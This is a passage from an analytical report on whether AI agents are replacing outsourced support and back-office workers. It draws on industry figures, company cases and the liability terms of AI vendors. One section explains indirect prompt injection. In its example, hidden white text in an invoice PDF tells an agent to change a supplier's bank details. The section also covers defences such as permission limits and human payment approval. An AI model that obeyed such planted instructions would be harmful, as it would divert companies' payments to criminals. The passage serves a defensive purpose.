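|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,040 | +40 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 1,040 | −60 |
| 30% | 1,300 | 1,040 | −260 |

The provider's annual reports would show the same 4% growth in all three rows. Slok assumes something close to the first row, in which lower prices caused all the extra demand. Those who think hiring would have been higher without AI assume something closer to the third.

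In the first row, the provider keeps all 1,000 workers only if clients respond strongly to price. After a 20% cut in labour per case, it needs 25% more cases, which it has to attract with a 15% discount. A lower price for support won't cause the pump maker's customers to have more problems with their pumps, although the pump maker might start to offer support at weekends or in Spanish. The extra cases also create jobs only if people do some of the work on them, since an agent that could settle them from start to finish would let support grow without more workers. The productivity gain of about 15% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured among support staff could likewise lead to more work or fewer workers, depending on demand.

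Offshore employment can also grow because work moves between countries. If an American company closes a 100-person support team in Ohio, moves the work to Manila and has an agent do 40% of it, the Philippines gains 60 jobs. This appears as growth in the national figures, although the agent does the work of 40 people.

Long contracts spread any replacement over several years. If every client cut its provider's staff by 10% when renewing a three-year contract, industry employment would fall by about 3% a year, which new clients could easily offset. The 2025 totals predate most of the recent progress in agents, so they are weak evidence of what agents can replace now. The Indian figures for late 2026 are more relevant, and they still show four of the five largest companies growing.

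### US restrictions and other causes

A fall in Philippine employment wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. Clients might choose Egypt or Colombia instead, or put off decisions because the economy is uncertain. The United States is also considering measures to discourage offshoring. Punongbayan cites the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, to bring call-centre work back to the country. He says clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any of these rules take effect, and that researchers should study this separately from automation.

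Comparing providers' American clients with their European and Australian ones could help separate the effects of the proposals from those of AI. All of these clients can buy the same AI, but the proposals mainly threaten the American ones. If only the American clients stopped adding staff in Manila, the proposals would be the likelier explanation. If all of them stopped, AI or a general slowdown would be likelier. The comparison would work better with staffing figures for each client, which providers have but rarely publish.

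A rule that discourages offshoring could also encourage automation. In the earlier example of 1,000 support cases, adding an AI agent saved 3% with a human team in Manila and 31% with one in the United States. Pushing the pump maker to bring its support home would therefore give it a much stronger reason to automate, unless the rule also restricted AI agents. The Manila team would lose its work because of the rule, and an AI agent might then do much of that work.

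## Firms' own accounts of handing work to agents and keeping it with people

A client that cancels an outsourcing contract knows whether an agent took over the work, but industry totals don't include this information. Some companies have told researchers or reporters what they did. However, they choose what to disclose, and several of those that said the most were selling AI products or preparing to sell shares.

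### The claim that savings come from cancelled contracts

*The GenAI Divide* did much to popularise the idea that AI replaces outsourced workers before a company's own staff. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote it for Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

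Challapally and colleagues conclude that the real gains came from "replacing BPOs and external agencies, not cutting internal staff". The most successful companies saved $2–10 million a year by ending BPO contracts for customer service and document processing, and spent 30% less on outside creative agencies. But the researchers don't report how many companies ended a contract, how large the contracts were or what the replacement cost.

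One example suggests that firms' accounts leave out some costs. Challapally said in Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* that a company saved $8 million a year by spending $8,000 on an AI tool. At $12 an hour, $8 million pays for about 333 full-time offshore workers for a year, so the tool would have cost $24 for each worker it replaced. The $8,000 figure may be accurate, but it can hardly include the cost of connecting the tool to the company's systems, checking its output and handling exceptions.

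The account of job losses is also inconsistent. Challapally told Axios that there didn't seem to be any layoffs, and according to the report, the savings came without "material workforce reduction". Yet the report puts layoffs due to AI at 5–20% of customer support and administrative processing work in the companies affected. Some of those laid off may have been outsourced workers, which would reconcile the two statements, but the report doesn't distinguish them from employees.

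Most critics have focused on the report's other claim, that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report gives little information about who took part or how the researchers reached the figure. Wiblin, of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, pointed out in April 2026 that 60% of the organisations had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had tried one and 5% had put one into successful use. A quarter of those that tried one therefore succeeded. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin suspects, it represents two or three companies.

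Wiblin also notes that the four authors all work on AI agents, and that they recommend agents in their report, including NANDA's own framework, without disclosing this interest. The outsourcing claim has the same weaknesses as the 95% figure. It comes from the same small sample, and people who develop agents benefit if companies believe that agents can replace a $10 million contract.

The claim could still be true of a few companies. Even if all 52 organisations had saved $10 million a year, the total would be $520 million, less than 0.2% of Tan's $300 billion estimate for the outsourcing industry. Savings that small are compatible with the continued growth of the Philippine and Indian industries.

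### Klarna's assistant and its outsourced staff

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a customer support assistant running on OpenAI's models in early 2024. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its support chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers were resolving their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

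With 700 staff, each person would have handled nearly 3,300 conversations a month, or about one every three minutes. That is possible if staff handle several chats at once, or if many of the conversations were simple enough to handle quickly. A saving of $40 million from 700 staff would be about $57,000 each, or $29 an hour, well above the offshore rates that outsourcing companies publish. Either Klarna's outsourced staff were expensive or the $40 million included gains other than labour savings.

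In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, according to Fortune (2025). Klarna started hiring people so that customers could always reach a human, and many news outlets reported that its AI project had failed.

PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could log in when they wanted to work, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna was paying outsourcing firms to provide. The new workers would therefore take work from the outsourcing firms, while the AI assistant kept its share. Siemiatkowski rejected reports that Klarna was retreating from AI, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying that the assistant was still handling about 1.3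 million errands a month.

Klarna has since made larger claims. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced nobody who left, its workforce would fall below 2,000 in about two years, so the plan leaves room for some hiring.

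Klarna also reports that its headcount fell 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. This is weak evidence about support work, because the headcount excludes the staff of outsourcing firms and the period begins more than a year before the assistant's launch.

Klarna's accounts are more useful because they include what it spends on customer service. The table combines the costs Klarna published for the second quarter of 2026 with the sales growth reported in EMARKETER's *Klarna’s user spend isn’t keeping up with merchant partner growth*.

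| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and operations | $51 million | $58 million | +14% |
| Customers' purchases | $31.0 billion | $36.6 billion | +18% |
| Revenue | $820 million | $1,042 million | +27% |
| Service cost per $1,000 of purchases | $1.64 | $1.58 | −4% |

Klarna's service costs are still growing, though more slowly than its business. The figures include other operations, so the cost of support alone may have grown faster or more slowly. Much of the saving from the assistant probably came in 2024, before this comparison begins. Since then, the cost of serving a given volume of purchases has fallen only slightly.

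### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of them were customer service jobs that the bank expected a new AI voice bot to make unnecessary. The bank said the bot was reducing the number of calls staff had to answer.

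Staff told the union the opposite, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, which describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal. In August, the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had wrongly decided it no longer needed the 45 jobs. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had apologised to the workers and let them choose between staying and voluntary redundancy, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

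The bank reversed the job cuts but didn't announce plans to withdraw the voice bot. A bot can answer many calls and still leave staff with more work if total calls rise or the remaining ones take longer. The bank's mistake was committing to job cuts before it knew how much work would remain.

The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, said in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that the bank had tried "to dress up job cuts as innovation". Investors may respond better to a company that credits AI for layoffs than to one that admits it hired too many people. The union represents the workers and has its own reasons to blame management. Whether the bank miscalculated or wanted an excuse, its July announcement was poor evidence that the bot could do the work.

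The mistake became public because the workers were the bank's own employees and their union could challenge it. If the bank had instead cancelled 45 positions at a provider in Manila and restored them a month later, the only trace might have been a change on an invoice. Failed attempts to replace outsourced workers are therefore probably even less visible than failed attempts to replace employees.

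### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce sells AI agents under the name Agentforce and uses them for its own customer support. In 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support workforce by almost half, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. Agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations. KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* gives the earlier support workforce as 9,000, so a cut of 4,000 would be 44%. Some of the 4,000 may have stayed at Salesforce, which said at the time that it had moved hundreds of support workers to other teams.

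Salesforce's later figures make the connection between the agents and the job cuts less clear. By April 2026, its agents had handled 3 million conversations in just over a year, while support cases had fallen by 8%, or more than 170,000, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 18 conversations for each one-case drop. Many customers probably asked the agents things they would otherwise have looked up in a help article. The agents may also have prevented more cases than this drop reflects, because the company's customer base was growing.

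This matters to a client that pays per resolution. If 70% of the 3 million conversations ended in a resolution, a client paying Salesforce's list price of $2 would spend $4.2 million, or about $25 for each case by which the total fell. If the caseload would otherwise have grown by 10%, the cost would be about $11 per case avoided. Both figures are far above the Manila team's $2 per case in the earlier example, although Salesforce's own support cases are probably more technical and expensive.

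The 8% fall in cases also explains only a small part of the 44% fall in staff. At the old rate of cases per worker, the company would have needed about 720 fewer people. The remaining workers may have become much faster with AI assistance, or the company may have needed fewer people for other reasons. The company may also count cases in a way that leaves out some of the work.

Salesforce expects its caseload to keep falling. Its detailed records could settle how much human work the agents replaced. But Salesforce also sells Agentforce, and Benioff calls the company "customer zero" for it, so the account of its own support department also advertises the product.

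### Surveys of other companies

Surveys include companies that wouldn't advertise their results, but most surveys don't separate agents from other kinds of AI. ISG, which advises companies on outsourcing, reports in *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share in 2024, but that cost savings were below expectations. An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, cited by Fortune, found that a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return and 16% had spread across the whole company.

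Fortune (2025) also cites an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, but S&P itself reported that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects. Neither figure measures the share of agents that failed at outsourced work. A company may also abandon a pilot for reasons other than the model's errors, such as a manager leaving or a better product appearing.

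About 40% of employers expect to reduce their workforces as AI automates tasks, according to Fortune. Commonwealth Bank would have been among them in July 2025, but it had changed its mind by the end of August. A survey asking which contracts companies had ended, and whether they had since hired anyone to do the same work, would be much more informative than one about their expectations.

### What production agents are allowed to do

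For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned builders of agents rather than company executives. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and focused on the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some results come from far fewer than 86 systems.

| Finding | Share | Sample |
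|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| Fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey responses |
| People check whether outputs are right | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| An AI judge checks outputs | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| Fixed rules check outputs | 42% | 31 survey responses |
| Developers set the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |

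Ten steps may be enough for an ordinary outsourced task. The agent that found the overpriced seals took about seven, including its query to the supplier. Limits like these are a bigger obstacle to long, open-ended projects than to invoice processing.

Practitioners most often chose technical performance, including reliability, as their main difficulty (38%, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance). In interviews, they said they made agents dependable mainly by restricting them. Some agents could read a system but not change it. Others worked in an isolated copy of the system, where software checked their changes before anyone applied them.

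About half of the agents' users were the company's own employees, who can catch errors before customers see them. Even agents for outside customers typically assisted an expert who made the final check. These agents are more like the support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied than the replacements for BPO providers that investors describe. However, 72% of practitioners said they had built their agent partly to reduce hours of human work, so many of these systems probably replace some labour.

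The sample leans towards success, because Pan and colleagues looked for agents in use and found many of them through professional contacts. Companies that sell AI and consulting, including Google, IBM and Accenture, supported the research. Teams whose projects failed would probably have given different reasons for failure. Models have improved greatly since the study, and some of the step limits of 2025 may now be unnecessary.

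Firms have been slower to automate checking. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products that use language models, found that they wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert judgement.

### An agent that seeks insurers' approval

One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had automated requests for insurers' approval of treatments, a back-office task that healthcare companies often outsource. For some treatments, a clinician has to get this approval beforehand by collecting the patient's records and showing that the treatment meets the insurer's rules.

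The agent follows a fixed sequence. It looks up what the patient's insurance covers, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks in the application. It decides how to complete each stage but can't skip or add stages. An AI judge then gives each result a confidence score. Human experts review the low-confidence results and a random sample of the others.

Testing the agent was expensive because medical records aren't public, so the team had to spend months collecting and labelling examples. Mistakes in live use can take a long time to discover, since the first sign may be a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment.

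The agent takes minutes, and practitioners with such agents said the agents were about ten times as fast as people. But the company is anonymous, so outsiders can't check how many hours its clinicians saved or whether it had previously outsourced the work. The case is good evidence that a company trusts an agent with part of a sensitive back-office process, but not that the agent ended an outsourcing contract.

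### Approval, sampling and escalation

Companies can have a person approve each action before the agent takes it, review a random sample afterwards, or review only the items that the agent or another check marks as doubtful. The insurance team combined the last two methods.

These arrangements differ greatly in cost and results. Suppose an agent processes 6,000 invoices a year, about one Manila clerk's workload, and gets 97% right, which leaves 180 wrong. Each review costs $0.75 and catches nine errors in ten. Suppose also that half of the errors are in the tenth of invoices the agent is least confident about. That is a plausible guess, given how weakly agents' confidence predicts their mistakes.

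| Arrangement | Reviews a year | Cost of reviews | Wrong invoices that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every invoice | 6,000 | $4,500 | 18 |
| Escalate the least confident tenth | 600 | $450 | 99 |
| Check a random 5% | 300 | $225 | 172 |
| Escalate a tenth and sample 5% of the rest | 870 | $653 | 95 |

Approving every invoice costs about $3,850 more than the combination and stops 77 more errors, or $50 per additional error stopped. It is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than $53, which is that $50 plus the $3 it takes to redo the invoice.

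Checking a random sample of invoices catches few errors, but it can reveal that the agent has got worse. It also tests the agent's confidence scores because, unlike escalation, it includes invoices with high scores. A small sample gives limited reassurance. If a reviewer who misses nothing finds no errors in 300 invoices, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

All these figures depend on reviewers paying attention, which gets harder as agents improve and errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If invoice reviewers missed 30% of errors, 54 wrong invoices a year would get through full approval instead of 18.

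Better AI can also lead people to put in less effort. In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications with advice from an AI. Recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed applications less accurately than those with a worse one, because they relied on it more and spent less time on each application.

Neither experiment used invoices, so the pump maker would have to measure its own reviewers. It could add invoices with known errors to their queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Many airports test their screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of bags. The added invoices would also keep errors common enough for reviewers to expect them.

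### Access and hidden instructions

An agent needs access to a company's records to be useful, which creates a separate risk. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data. One buyer told Challapally and colleagues, "I can't risk client data mixing with someone else's model". The insurance team addressed this concern by getting its model provider to agree not to train on patients' records.

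A contract like that doesn't protect the company from instructions hidden in documents. A criminal could send the pump maker an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account number. A clerk wouldn't see it, but software that extracts text from the PDF would pass it to the agent's model. The model receives its own instructions and the document as text in the same session, and it may follow the criminal's instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

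Criminals deceive clerks as well as agents with fake invoices and emails. But clerks differ, and one who falls for a trick may be suspicious the next time. If thousands of companies use the same agent, a hidden instruction that works at one may work at all of them until somebody notices.

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but some attacks may still succeed, so a company can also limit what a deceived agent can do. Microsoft, for example, blocks new supplier records until a person releases them. If an agent can read invoices and draft entries but has no permission to change bank details or send money, a hidden instruction could still corrupt a draft, but the agent couldn't carry out a fraudulent payment. This is a good reason to keep payment approval with people even when the agent makes fewer ordinary errors than they do.

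Pan and colleagues found that teams put quality and correctness ahead of security and relied on restrictions like these for protection. Relying on them may be enough for an agent that only writes reports for employees, but it becomes a weakness if the company later gives the same agent permission to act.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

A company remains liable for what its agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt had bought full-price tickets after a death in the family. The airline's chatbot had wrongly said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

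The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The airline would probably also have lost if an outsourced worker had given the same advice, but it might then have recovered the money from the outsourcing provider.

Banks also have to answer to their regulators for work they outsource. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that relies on an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. American regulators took the same position in their 2023 guidance on banks' use of third parties. A bank that pays another company to screen its customers for money laundering is still responsible for making sure the screening is done properly, so it needs a supplier it can inspect and, if necessary, replace.

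Outsourcing providers have long offered contracts for this purpose, while companies that sell access to AI models usually offer much less.

| Protection | Typical outsourcing contract | Typical standard terms for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Service level | Turnaround time and error rate | At most, how often the service is available |
| Client's losses | Provider pays up to a negotiated limit | Vendor pays up to about a year's fees |
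| Claims by outsiders (indemnity) | Often includes data breaches and staff misconduct | Mainly copyright claims |
| Audit | Client can inspect records and working practices | Vendor supplies security reports |

The standard commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Under the standard terms, if the pump maker spent $0.40 on each of 6,000 invoices a year, the limit would be about $2,400, or 6% of a $40,000 payment sent to the wrong account.

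A vendor that sells finished agents and charges per resolution gives up its fee when the agent fails. This is closer to a service-level commitment than anything in a model provider's terms, but the fee is tiny compared with the possible loss. If a support agent wrongly promises a customer a $500 refund, the business using it gets back only the $0.99 charge.

Insurance could fill part of the gap. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Insurers need to know how often an agent fails and how much the failures cost, but rare, expensive errors are the hardest to measure.

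Challapally and colleagues found that the most successful buyers judged AI vendors by business results, much as they would judge a business process outsourcing (BPO) provider. One head of procurement at a consumer goods company preferred to wait for an AI-enhanced service from the company's existing BPO partner, which already knew its policies and processes, rather than switch to an unknown vendor.

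That preference also makes sense for legal reasons. A provider that runs an agent inside its own service can offer the pump maker the same error rates, audit rights and liability limit as before. The provider bears the difference between what it owes the client and what it can recover from the AI vendor. If it has promised to cover losses of up to $100,000 and its vendor will pay no more than $2,400, it has a strong reason to keep people checking changes to bank details, even after dismissing the clerks who typed in the invoices.
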